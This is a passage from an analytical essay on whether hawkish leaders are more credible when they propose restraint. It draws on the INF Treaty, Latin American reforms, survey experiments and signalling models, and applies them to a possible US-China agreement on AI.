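As an actor, Reagan had fought over communist influence in Hollywood, and anti-communism drew him into politics. In 1976 he challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination, attacking *détente*, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, he called détente a "one-way street". Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that by that November the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to Carter's arms control efforts. Among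 them were Reagan himself and Richard Perle, who told the press that he didn't believe treaties with the Russians would make the world safer.

Reagan's private views were more complicated. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, Leffler (2018) writes that Reagan hated nuclear weapons and was appalled that he would have six minutes to decide whether to "unleash Armageddon". Reagan told one adviser in 1977 that his approach to the Cold War was "We win, they lose." But when his political consultant asked him in 1980 why he was running for president, he answered, "To end the Cold War." Thomas Reed, who worked for him on national security, later wrote that "Reagan was not a hawk."

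The talks that led to the treaty began in November 1981 and concerned intermediate-range missiles, which could strike targets across Europe but could not cross the Atlantic. Reagan offered to cancel a planned American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles it had already deployed. The offer looked so one-sided that many observers thought he wanted the Soviets to refuse. They did, and they walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983.

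In a televised speech on January 16, 1984, Reagan stressed the common interests of the United States and the Soviet Union and called nuclear war the greatest threat to both. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* presents Beth Fischer's argument that this speech was the turning point in his policy. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't take power until March 1985, so if Fischer is right, Reagan wasn't simply responding to a friendlier opponent. He may have been responding to what he had learned in office. He wrote that three years had taught him "something surprising about the Russians": many of their leaders were genuinely afraid of America. This is close to the private knowledge that Cukierman and Tommasi have in mind. But 1984 was an election year, and a speech about peace could also have helped him win votes.

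Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in 1986, where they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Ken Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, thought "they were in fairyland". The Reykjavik talks failed because Reagan refused to give up testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile defense system. But Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev believed that their last conversation there convinced Gorbachev that he and Reagan could work together. A few months later, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defense as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles.

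Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 300 and 3,400 miles, some 2,611 in total. These carried only about 4 percent of the superpowers' warheads, but no earlier agreement had cut offensive nuclear weapons. Each side also accepted inspectors on its territory. Americans would live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors would live beside one in Utah. The inspections let each government check that the missiles were gone without relying on the other's reputation.

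### Selling the treaty to the Senate

Reagan's oldest allies were furious about the treaty. The Los Angeles Times, in *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*, quoted Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus calling Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The fundraiser Richard Viguerie complained that Reagan had changed sides. The two men founded an Anti-Appeasement Alliance with about 25 members, and *National Review*, the leading conservative magazine, devoted an issue to "Reagan's Suicide Pact". Every Republican hoping to succeed Reagan, except Vice President George Bush, denounced the treaty or declined to back it.

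These people knew Reagan's record better than anyone, and they concluded that he had changed rather than that the facts had. Phillips attributed the treaty to "a strong wife and a strong staff". Reagan answered that his critics didn't know how thoroughly inspectors would check for cheating and had accepted, deep down, that war was inevitable.

Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the Senate opposition to the INF treaty. He argued that Gorbachev lacked the authority to sign for the Soviet Union. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* says he even attacked the treaty from the left, arguing that it spared the warheads, which the two countries could aim at each other again. Opponents tried ten times to amend the text. The Los Angeles Times article *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* reported that none of these attempts won more than 26 votes. The Senate approved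 the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on May 27, 1988.

Reagan needed Democrats to get the INF Treaty approved in time for his Moscow summit. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, Democrats forced the vote while conservative Republicans were willing to let the debate drag on. In return, Democrats got a provision that a president may not change the Senate's interpretation of a treaty without its consent. They wanted it because the administration had tried to reinterpret an earlier treaty to permit tests of its missile shield. So even a president with Reagan's hawkish credentials had to make a concession to the doves.

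Most of those Democrats would presumably have voted for the same treaty if a Democratic president had signed it, so Reagan's reputation mattered for the Republican votes. Democrats held 54 of the 100 seats, so a treaty needed about a dozen Republicans to reach the required two-thirds, and Reagan got about forty. Nobody knows how many a Democrat would have got, but Carter had withdrawn his own arms treaty from the Senate in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

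A hawk who proposes restraint should therefore not expect to persuade the other hawks. Reagan lost the most committed ones but won over ordinary Republicans, who needed some assurance that the treaty was safe and had an election coming in November. A diplomat recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (2012) that Republicans wanted a treaty that election year to vindicate Reagan's slogan of "peace through strength".

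### Was it Reagan's reputation?

Gorbachev had strong reasons to make a deal with any American president. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and he wanted to spend less on weapons and more on raising living standards. Leffler admires Reagan's diplomacy but calls him Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner" and says that Gorbachev gradually made all the key concessions. Gorbachev also had a more immediate military reason. *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, attributes the treaty to the unity of the NATO allies and to Gorbachev's realization that having no intermediate-range missiles on either side was better than facing the new American ones.

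Some of Reagan's admirers argue that his military buildup won the Cold War. In *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war*, Boot (2024) argues that this is a myth that now encourages mistaken policies towards China. Leffler admits that many Soviet officials credited the missile shield with forcing their country to change, but Gorbachev denied having feared it, and Chernyaev doubted that American military power had played any role in their decisions. Even if the buildup did matter, it's evidence about the effect of pressure rather than credibility, because a dove who had deployed the same missiles might have got the same treaty.

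There is better evidence that Reagan's standing at home reassured Gorbachev. Leffler reports that Gorbachev believed Americans trusted Reagan, so a deal with him would last. In July 1986 Nixon visited Gorbachev and urged him not to wait for a more dovish successor. After Reagan's death in 2004, Gorbachev wrote that this public trust had been Reagan's most important attribute. A eulogy is weak evidence, but the belief is plausible because Gorbachev had seen what happened to Carter's treaty. However, Gorbachev could not choose a dove over Reagan; he could only deal with Reagan or wait until 1989 for the next president.

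Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons complicates the story more than any of this. If he had wanted to get rid of them all along, the treaty seemed against type only because the public had misjudged him. Voters who reasoned that even Reagan now thought the treaty safe took his support as evidence about the Soviet Union, when it was partly evidence about Reagan. Goldfien assumes in a footnote that what leaders want and what people think they want tend to go together. In Reagan's case they differed, and this helped him. In the same way, an accelerationist who had privately dreaded AI for years could call for a halt and get more credit than the call deserved.

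### Elected hawks and unelected doves

Reagan and Begin are the usual examples in this literature, and Goldfien asks why their partners were both doves. He argues that a leader who wants to end a rivalry must be able to win support for peace at home and be willing to make it abroad. Hawks can win that support more easily because voters know they dislike compromise, while doves are more willing to make peace.

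Which advantage matters more depends on whether the leader faces elections. An elected leader needs the hawk's credibility to persuade voters, but a dovish dictator can act without persuading the public. Gorbachev removed his hard-line foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and surrounded himself with officials who wanted cooperation, whereas an elected dove might have felt obliged to appoint some hawks for protection. Goldfien therefore thinks the most promising pair is an elected hawk and an unelected dove. Each also has reason to want the other as a partner, since the hawk can get an agreement past the voters and the dove sincerely wants one. Goldfien mentions that Israel later made peace with the dovish King Hussein of Jordan but not with Hafez al-Assad, the hawkish dictator of Syria.

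His two main cases are Reagan with Gorbachev and Begin with Sadat. He picked them because they have little else in common. Egypt and Israel shared a border and were fighting over territory, unlike the superpowers. Soviet power was declining relative to America's, but Egypt had been catching up with Israel. Gorbachev answered to a party elite and Sadat to hardly anyone. If the same pairing led to peace in such different circumstances, the circumstances probably don't explain it.

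This design can rule out a factor only if the two cases differ on it. Both Gorbachev and Sadat led countries in economic trouble and hoped peace would ease the burden of military spending, so economic need might explain their behavior just as well as dovishness does. And because both cases have the same pairing and the same good result, they can't show that another pairing would have led to a worse one.

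Goldfien acknowledges the second problem and tries to compensate with comparisons within each case. For example, approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he did the same. But the two presidents were dealing with different Soviet leaders. Carter faced Leonid Brezhnev, who invaded Afghanistan. By the time Reagan signed the INF treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favorably as unfavorably. The ideal comparison would have Carter seeking cooperation with Gorbachev too, but Carter left office before Gorbachev came to power.

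Nixon and Mao don't fit the pattern well either. Mao wasn't a dove. He admitted to Nixon that people like him "sound a lot of big cannons", and gave as an example the slogan that the whole world should unite to defeat imperialism. He also faced opposition, and told Nixon that a group opposed to contact with the Americans had fled the country by airplane. Fear of the Soviet Union seems to have made Mao willing to cooperate with the United States, as a preference for compromise did with Gorbachev. Goldfien's theory is only about what is likely, so one exception doesn't refute it. But this exception is encouraging for anyone hoping for an agreement on AI, because it suggests that a Chinese leader who feared something more than the United States could agree to one without being a dove.

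### Populists who freed markets

There are more economic cases, and Cukierman and Tommasi rely on them heavily. Víctor Paz Estenssoro had pursued inflationary spending in an earlier term as president of Bolivia, but in 1985 he carried out an orthodox program to stop inflation. Carlos Menem led Argentina's Peronists, a party closely associated with protectionism, but he privatized state companies and opened the economy to trade. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 with support from the left, then introduced tough market reforms. Inflation fell from 7,650 percent in 1990 to 57 percent in 1992.

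Reformers whose policies were less surprising had a harder time. Menem's predecessor, Raúl Alfonsín, came from a centrist party, and unions linked to the Peronists fiercely resisted his attempts to privatize. Fernando Collor, who won Brazil's presidency as the center-right candidate, promised to liberalize the economy but achieved little.

Cukierman and Tommasi also note that right-wing governments carried out only 3 of the 13 market reforms covered in a volume of case studies that the economist John Williamson published in 1994. Two of those 3 governments were military dictatorships, in Chile and South Korea, which didn't need to convince voters.

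The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Williamson commissioned the studies from people who had played leading roles in the reforms, so they aren't a random sample of attempts. A government that isn't right-wing may be centrist, and then its reforms aren't very surprising. The count also has to be compared with how often the right was in power. If right-wing governments held office in about a quarter of the countries that needed reform, we would expect them to carry out about 3 of 13 reforms even if reputation made no difference. Cukierman and Tommasi themselves mention Margaret Thatcher, who privatized British industry as her supporters had hoped.

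A more serious difficulty is that the voters in their model approve the policy before it takes effect. Stokes shows in *Mandates and Democracy* that Menem and Fujimori never asked for such approval. Fujimori campaigned against sudden price increases, then imposed the largest in recent memory ten days after taking office. Menem had hinted that he would suspend payments on the foreign debt, but once elected he chose as his chief debt negotiator in Washington a former right-wing opponent who had called for full repayment. Whether they concealed their plans during the campaign or changed their minds very quickly afterward, their reputations did not persuade voters to accept the policy in advance.

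Voters did accept some of these switches afterwards. Stokes (2001), in *Elections and Economic Policy in Latin America*, a chapter of the same book, notes that two of the presidents who had switched most radically were among the most popular on the continent by the end of their first terms. Both changed their constitutions so that they could run again, and won. Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela, by contrast, promised a general wage increase, then abandoned the promise and took up market reform. He faced two coup attempts by officers angry about the reforms, and congress later impeached him for corruption.

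These cases fit Cowen and Sutter's account of retrospective voting better than they fit Cukierman and Tommasi's model. Peruvians forgave Fujimori after they saw prices stop soaring.

### The hawks who stayed at home

Historians remember Nixon's trip to China because it was surprising and because it worked, and they write less about hawks who never tried anything similar. President Dwight Eisenhower and his anti-communist secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, never came to terms with China, although on the usual theory they were ideally placed to do so. Mao reminded Nixon of those eight years of Republican government between Truman and Kennedy, and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, blamed Dulles's policies.

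Suppose that 100 hawks and 100 doves each lead a country with a bitter rival. Ten of the hawks attempt peace and 8 succeed, while 50 of the doves attempt it and 20 succeed. Hawks who try succeed twice as often, 80 percent of the time compared with 40 percent, but doves make more peace agreements overall because more of them try. A list of famous hawks who made peace would leave out the 90 hawks who never tried and the 20 doves who succeeded, whose agreements were less memorable because people expect doves to make peace.

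Hawks might succeed more often because they attempt peace only when the conditions are excellent, rather than because voters find them more credible. A dove who waited for the same conditions might do just as well.

Scholars also label the same leader differently. In their 1995 paper, Cukierman and Tommasi list Sadat with Begin and Nixon as a hawk who made peace, because he was the first Arab leader to fight a relatively effective war against Israel. The abstract of another version of the paper names only Begin and Nixon. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove, partly because Sadat told an American envoy at his predecessor's funeral in 1970 that all he wanted was peace. If Sadat can be classified either way, his peace with Israel can be used to support opposing theories.

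Goldfien guards against this by judging leaders on what they believed before they took office and early in their terms, so that a leader doesn't count as a dove just for making peace. The rule is sensible, but much of his evidence about Sadat comes from private conversations with American diplomats, which the Israeli public had not heard. Israelis knew Sadat as the man who had attacked on the holiest day of the Jewish year. He could have wanted an agreement because he was a dove, and still have astonished people by arriving in Jerusalem because they thought he was a hawk.

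A fair historical test would label every leader in advance as a hawk or a dove, by reputation as well as by belief, and count every attempt at peace, including the failures. Goldfien leaves a count across all rivalries to future research, and existing lists contain anywhere from several dozen to more than a hundred rivalries. Survey experiments avoid the problem by using a fictional leader, described at random to each respondent as either a hawk or a dove.

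## Do experiments find that people trust a hawk's offer?

The leading experiment is in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, by the political scientists Mattes and Weeks (2019). They asked 1,200 Americans to imagine a President Richards in office in 2027, when relations with China are very tense and the Arctic is a flash point. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that Richards was known as a hawk, and the rest read that he was known as a dove. Half of each group then read that he had pulled troops out of the Arctic and canceled exercises there, while the other half read that he had changed nothing. All respondents said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

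Some people may dislike doves whatever they do, so the experiment needs the president who changes nothing as a comparison. Comparing a dove who withdraws troops with a dove who leaves them in place removes the effect of that dislike. Mattes and Weeks (2018) reported in an article for general readers that withdrawing troops raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and disapproval of a hawk by 12, which gave the hawk a 23-point advantage.

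Hawks still lost support for making a peaceful gesture, just less than doves did. A president who cared only about the next day's polls would have left the troops where they were.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the dove still lost some support, but the hawk gained some. This was the only time in the experiment that a president became more popular. Unlike a dove, a hawk who expects the rival to cooperate therefore has something to gain at home from making an offer.

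### Sound policy or a moderate leader

The follow-up questions supported two possible reasons for the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that the withdrawal served the national interest when a hawk ordered it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model predicts. They were also more likely to think that a hawk who withdrew troops was a moderate.

A voter can approve of a hawk for turning out to be moderate without learning anything about China. The same could happen with AI. If an accelerationist president proposed safety tests, the proposal could be popular without being credible advice, because some voters might approve out of relief that the president was not a zealot while thinking AI no more dangerous than before.

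China's reaction offers a rough way to judge how much each reason matters. If voters used the president's reputation only as a clue to whether the withdrawal was wise, they would need that clue much less after seeing China cooperate, and the gap between hawk and dove should nearly close.

In a later experiment, *The Gendered Peace Premium*, Blair and Schwartz (2021) gave 2,141 Americans almost the same story. The hawk believed that peace depends on readiness to fight, and the dove believed that it depends on peaceful behavior. Before respondents knew China's reaction, withdrawing troops hurt the dove by 12.8 points more than it hurt the hawk. After they learned that China had also withdrawn its forces, the gap fell to 3.9 points. If reputation made no difference at that stage, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

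The hawk's advantage appeared again in a second test, but at roughly half its original size. Because the second sample was larger, 13 points is probably a better estimate than 23. Most of the gap disappeared once respondents could see that the policy had worked, which suggests that they had mainly been using the president's reputation to judge the policy.

### When voters have to guess

Both experiments told respondents what kind of leader they were judging, but real voters often don't know. In a 2014 poll that Blair and Schwartz mention, about a third of Americans thought Hillary Clinton was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove and a third weren't sure, even though she had already been a senator and secretary of state. A typical politician therefore probably gains less from a hawkish record than the experiments suggest.

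Voters who don't have a clear record to judge a president by may use other clues, such as gender. In a separate experiment with 892 people, Blair and Schwartz left out the president's reputation and varied only party, gender and policy. A female president lost 11.6 points more than a male one for withdrawing troops. Respondents were less likely to think she had chosen the best strategy for dealing with China, apparently because they assumed women lean towards peace anyway. When the researchers stated the president's reputation, the overall difference between men and women was no longer significant, although respondents still penalized women from the opposing party.

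The president's party made no significant difference in either of their experiments. An earlier study, Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), had suggested that it might. Trager and Vavreck described a foreign government massing troops on a smaller neighbor's border. They varied the president's party and response, assuming that voters see Republicans as more hawkish. Among independents, 65 percent disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out and let the invasion happen, compared with 23 percent for a Republican. But only 47 independents read a version in which the president stayed out, so one person's answer could move either figure by about four points.

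Across all respondents, the president's party had no significant effect on how they judged staying out. Democrats and Republicans mostly backed presidents of their own party, and this loyalty hid any effect of acting against type. If AI became a strongly partisan issue, party loyalty could also hide any effect of a politician changing sides on it.

Two other results from Trager and Vavreck fit the theory better. When the president fought a war and lost, 53 percent disapproved of a Republican and only 34 percent of a Democrat, as one would expect if voters suspect hawks of fighting unnecessary wars. And in a survey of 10,400 people, support from Republicans in Congress added 9 points to approval of a Democratic president who stayed out of a war, while support from Democrats added only 2 points for a Republican who did the same. A dovish president may thus gain some of the hawk's advantage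 by winning hawks' endorsement.

Outside experiments, the hawk's advantage is harder to find. *The Dove's Advantage* (Gillespie 2020), a master's thesis, compared the approval ratings of 128 national leaders in 31 countries between 1975 and 2018. Leaders of every leaning became more popular as they compromised more, and hawks gained no extra approval for it.

This result is only weak evidence against the theory, because leaders choose when to compromise. A dove who expects an angry reaction can wait until the public wants peace, so the anger never shows up in the ratings. The same caution could explain why compromise was popular in Gillespie's data but unpopular in the Arctic experiments, which randomly assigned some presidents to make a gesture that a real politician would have avoided.

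### Republicans on death panels and the climate

A call for restraint on AI usually includes a claim about how dangerous AI is. Experiments on political rumors resemble this case more than the Arctic story does, because they test whether an unexpected speaker can change people's factual beliefs.

During the fight over the American health care law of 2010, a rumor spread that "death panels" would decide which patients received care. According to MIT News, the real provisions concerned paying doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life options. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways of refuting the rumor. Republicans had a partisan interest in letting it spread, and Berinsky (2017) concludes that those who spoke against it were credible to citizens across the ideological spectrum. The original article, *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), however, limits the effect of unlikely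 sources to "certain circumstances".

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a similar test. As Michigan Public (2018) describes it, they gave people articles containing false information about the climate, followed by a correction attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or a scientist. The correction was most persuasive when it was attributed to the Republican. This held whatever the reader's politics, according to *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, an article from Scruggs's university.

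In a newspaper piece on the findings, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), the two researchers suggest that Republicans may be persuasive on climate change because such statements are rare and politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and lost his seat in a 2010 primary. If these speakers are believable because of the risk they take, voters will tend to remove the most believable ones from office.

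These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes a converted skeptic could change minds about AI, but a Republican who corrects an error about climate change is repeating what almost all climate scientists already say. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a converted skeptic would be taking one side of an open argument, and other experts would answer. Unexpected speakers also don't always have much effect. Chockalingam, Wu, Berlinski and colleagues report weaker results in *The Limited Effects of Partisan and Consensus Messaging in Correcting Science Misperceptions*.

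### When the hawk leads the other country

The experiments described so far did not test whether people trust a foreign hawk. In 2021, the researchers who ran the original Arctic experiment conducted two more surveys to find out how people see a hawk's offer when their own country receives it, and published the results in 2022.

The story was again set in the Arctic in 2027, but this time a fictional Russian leader made the gesture, announcing that he was closing some of Russia's bases there. He had a reputation for favoring either military or diplomatic solutions. American respondents could recommend that their president build more Arctic bases, keep the same number or close some. The researchers counted only closing bases as returning the gesture.

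In the scenario given to the survey's 2,186 respondents, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. About 30 percent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return when a hawk closed one Russian base, compared with 16 percentage points more when a dove did so.

The survey of 2,389 people reversed the balance, giving Russia nine bases and the United States seven. Now only about 17 percent wanted to return a hawk's gesture, and a dove's reputation added less than 3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In both surveys, respondents were still 31 points more likely to think that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. But when the United States was behind, believing the Russian leader was sincere did little to make them willing to give up bases.

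Some respondents read that the Russian leader was closing all but two of his bases, which would leave Russia open to exploitation if the United States did not follow. This tested whether a more generous offer could make up for a hawk's reputation.

| Local balance before the gesture | Russian bases closed | Average support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
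|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia stronger | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points |
| Russia stronger | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

The researchers predicted that a larger gesture would shrink the gap between hawk and dove. The gap fell from 16 points to 12 in one survey and rose from 3 to 6 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Belief in the leader's sincerity followed the same pattern. In the survey where the United States was stronger, the larger gesture reduced the dove's lead on sincerity only from 31 points to 28.

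Large concessions still worked, about equally well for hawks and doves. When Russia began as the stronger side, closing seven bases instead of one raised support for a matching American cut by 26 points, far more than a change in reputation did. A hawk who wants a rival to cooperate should therefore focus less on reputation and more on making an offer large enough to change the rival's position.

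This matters for AI because the United States has far more computing power than China. If Chinese officials reason like the Americans in these surveys, a small American concession that still left China behind would not persuade them, whoever made it. The researchers similarly think that American military power may make it hard for the United States to persuade weaker rivals to lower their defenses.

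Respondents favored the dove mainly because they thought he was sincere. The surveys did not support the idea that people prefer to answer a dove because he is easier to exploit, or that they feel safer answering a hawk because he would punish a refusal.

### How one reputation can help at home and hurt abroad

These results don't contradict the hawk's advantage at home, because voters are judging the hawk's advice and the rival is judging the hawk's intent.

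Suppose 10 hawks and 50 doves each offer peace to a rival. Of the hawks' offers, 9 would benefit the hawk's own country and 4 are tricks, meant to make the rival lower its guard. Of the doves' offers, 30 would benefit the dove's own country and 5 are tricks. Voters at home should then see a 90 percent chance that a hawk's offer benefits their country and a 60 percent chance that a dove's does. The rival should see a 60 percent chance that a hawk's offer is sincere and a 90 percent chance that a dove's is.

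The hawk's voters and the rival are both reasoning correctly from the same facts. Hawks make few offers that would harm their own country, which reassures their voters. But some offers benefit the hawk's country by deceiving the rival, and voters who care only about their own side have no reason to object to those.

An American president known for wanting to beat China at AI could face the same split over a joint halt. Goldfien's pairing of an elected hawk with an unelected dove would avoid the split, but only if a dove were in power in Beijing.

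The researchers also suggest that people who distrust a foreign hawk might feel reassured if they saw that the hawk had strong support at home, and might lose confidence in a foreign dove who met fierce criticism there. The hawk's advantage with voters could then reduce some of the distrust abroad, but their experiments did not test this.

They mention historical cases that are consistent with doves having an advantage abroad. Gorbachev, Willy Brandt of West Germany and Kim Dae-jung of South Korea all made progress with old enemies, while approaches to the United States by Fidel Castro of Cuba and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran failed. This list is as selective as the lists of famous hawks who made peace, and it leaves out Begin and Reagan.

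### Ordinary Americans and foreign officials

All the experiments with foreign leaders used American respondents, so the evidence on how rivals see a hawk comes from Americans judging a fictional Russian leader. The researchers expect people elsewhere, including in countries without elections, to be just as suspicious of hawks. That is plausible, but nobody in these surveys was Chinese, and none of the scenarios involved AI. Respondents could also assume that the bases were closing. A foreign government can't so easily confirm that a laboratory has stopped training a model, so its suspicion of a hawk might matter more.

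A small group of officials, rather than the public, would decide how to answer an American offer on AI. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking separately at respondents who most resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics. These respondents reacted to hawks and doves much as everyone else did.

Findings about voters, even well-educated ones, may not apply to diplomats. In *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) report that State Department employees had stronger preferences on matters of war and peace than ordinary Americans who took part in the same experiments. Officials also have intelligence reports on the leader making the offer. Those reports could make them rely less on reputation than voters do, or could record so many years of hostile speeches and decisions that one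 friendly gesture would hardly count.

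## Does restraint last longer when a former opponent begins it?

Voters can believe a speed-leaning leader who calls for restraint on AI because they know the leader dislikes restraint, but that dislike remains after the policy is in place. In the worked example based on Cukierman and Tommasi's model, restraint is at 1 on the policy line, severe danger is at 1.2, and the leader leans 0.6 towards speed. The median voter prefers restraint to the existing rules whenever the danger is above 0.5, but the leader prefers it only when the danger is above 1.1. If the danger fell from 1.2 to 1, the leader would want to drop restraint while voters still wanted it. A leader who leaned equally far the other way would keep restraint even if the danger fell to zero.

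Things other than the danger can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They describe two reasons a promise that rivals believe today might fail later. One is a "type shift", in which new officials replace those who made the promise, or the same officials come to want different things. The other is a "power shift", in which the United States makes the promise while it has little to gain by breaking it, but has to keep it after AI has made it far stronger than its rivals.

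### Schultz's model of two rivals and an election

In 2005, Schultz modeled which leaders begin cooperation with a rival and when that cooperation lasts. In each of two periods, two states choose whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other would return its cooperation or take advantage of it. One of the states holds an election between a hawkish party and a dovish party. A party's reputation is public but its true preferences are not, so a party with a hawkish reputation may be moderate, and willing to cooperate if its rival does too.

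Schultz found that when trust is low and conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to make the first move toward cooperation has a hawkish reputation but moderate preferences. Some invented numbers show why. Any leader loses 4 if the rival takes advantage of an offer. A dove loses another 8, because voters conclude that the dove was naive and elect the hawks, while a hawk loses only another 2, because few voters suspect hawks of being naive.

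| Leader | Gain if the rival cooperates | Loss if the rival takes advantage | Average result if the rival is 40% likely to cooperate | Average result if the rival is 70% likely to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 12 | 12 | −2.4 | +4.8 |
| Moderate hawk | 10 | 6 | +0.4 | +5.2 |
| Extreme hawk | 2 | 6 | −2.8 | −0.4 |

At 40 percent, only the moderate hawk makes an offer. The dove wants peace more but faces too much political risk, and the extreme hawk doesn't want peace enough. At 70 percent, the dove makes an offer too. The more damage conflict does, the more a leader gains by ending it. If conflict did less damage, so that the moderate hawk gained only 8 from peace, the average result of an offer at 40 percent would be −0.4 and nobody would make one.

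Doves can still do better in the short term, because a rival finds their offers easier to believe. In the Arctic surveys, Americans judging a fictional Russian leader's offer found it more believable from a dove when their own side was stronger. A rival may also want to help a dove stay in office. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare 2014) argues that adversaries concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because a dove who gets nothing may lose power to someone tougher.

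Cooperation is more likely to survive later shocks, such as a change of government, if a hawk begins it. Suppose the rival is 90 percent sure that the dovish party would keep an agreement but only 30 percent sure that the hawkish party would, and that each party has an even chance of winning the election. If a dove makes the agreement and so proves the dovish party's willingness, the chance that the agreement survives the election is the average of 100 and 30, or 65 percent. If a hawk makes it, the chance is the average of 100 and 90, or 95 percent. The rival learns more when a hawk cooperates because it had more doubts about the hawkish party.

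The same reasoning applies if relations worsen. Hawks who opposed a dove's agreement can say they were right, but hawks who made the agreement would have to disown it.

This advantage depends on how well a leader's behavior predicts what later leaders of the same party will do. If the rival can infer nothing about them from it, the agreement has a 60 percent chance of surviving (the average of 90 and 30), whichever party began it. Patell and Guest point out that standard signaling models assume a state's type never changes, when in reality it can change a great deal. An accelerationist president who imposed restraint on a reluctant party would therefore reassure Beijing much less than one who had persuaded the party to support it.

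### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that can't count on its successors' goodwill can try to ensure that breaking its promise would hurt them. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) credits the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American threats of war believable. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) named the two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *tie their hands* when they will suffer a loss only if they break their word, and *sink costs* when they take the loss immediately, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

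Fearon's model is about showing resolve. Patell and Guest adapted it to a country that wants to show it is harmless, and found that sinking costs no longer works. Suppose China is considering an attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Each side would lose 10 from the attack, and an aggressive American government could gain 50 by exploiting its lead later. A peaceful government would accept a loss of up to 10 to convince China not to attack. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 60, because it would avoid the attack and also gain the 50. The aggressive government would accept any loss that the peaceful one would, so China can't tell from the loss which kind of government it faces.

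Tying hands can work largely regardless of anyone's reputation. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 50 or more for the United States, even an aggressive government would have no reason to break it. China wouldn't need to know which kind of government it was facing, and it wouldn't matter whether a hawk or a dove had made the promise.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. A hawk would probably face a smaller penalty than a dove for breaking a public promise, because the hawk's supporters never wanted restraint and might cheer when it ended, while the dove's supporters would feel betrayed.

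*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two methods. *Installment costs* are future costs that a government must pay whatever happens, such as the expense of maintaining a military base abroad. *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but a government can recover them later if it keeps its word. In Quek's experiments, high costs of every kind made a signal more credible, but only reducible costs helped when they were low. Patell and Guest suggest applying reducible costs to AI by placing assets in escrow, which the United States would recover if it kept its promise and forfeit if it didn't.

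CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives more familiar examples of costly signals in AI. Public commitments to test models are an example of tying hands, testing facilities are an example of sunk costs, and long-term accounting for data center chips is an example of installment costs. But Quek warns that a government may stop paying installments. The next budget could end a promise to fund chip inspectors every year, unless something else forces the government to keep paying.

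### Why a doubted reformer has to go further

In *Promises, Promises*, Rodrik (1988) studied governments that promise free trade to a public that has seen many reforms collapse. He imagined a liberalizing government that wants to abolish tariffs (taxes on imports) and a redistributive government that wants to keep them because it gives the revenue to a favored group. Foreign lenders offer aid to any government that abolishes its tariffs, so the redistributive government may abolish them until it has collected the money. The public then can't tell which kind it has.

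Rodrik's solution is for the sincere government to go "overboard" by subsidizing imports instead of merely abolishing tariffs. This is a worse policy in itself, but it hurts a pretender more than a sincere government. Suppose the aid is worth 10 to a pretender and it loses 6 by giving up tariffs for a while, so it gains 4 by pretending. If reform also requires a subsidy, the pretender loses another 5 because the money would otherwise have gone to its favored group, and pretending leaves it 1 worse off. The sincere government might lose only 2 from the same subsidy, and it would accept that if the public's trust were worth more than 2.

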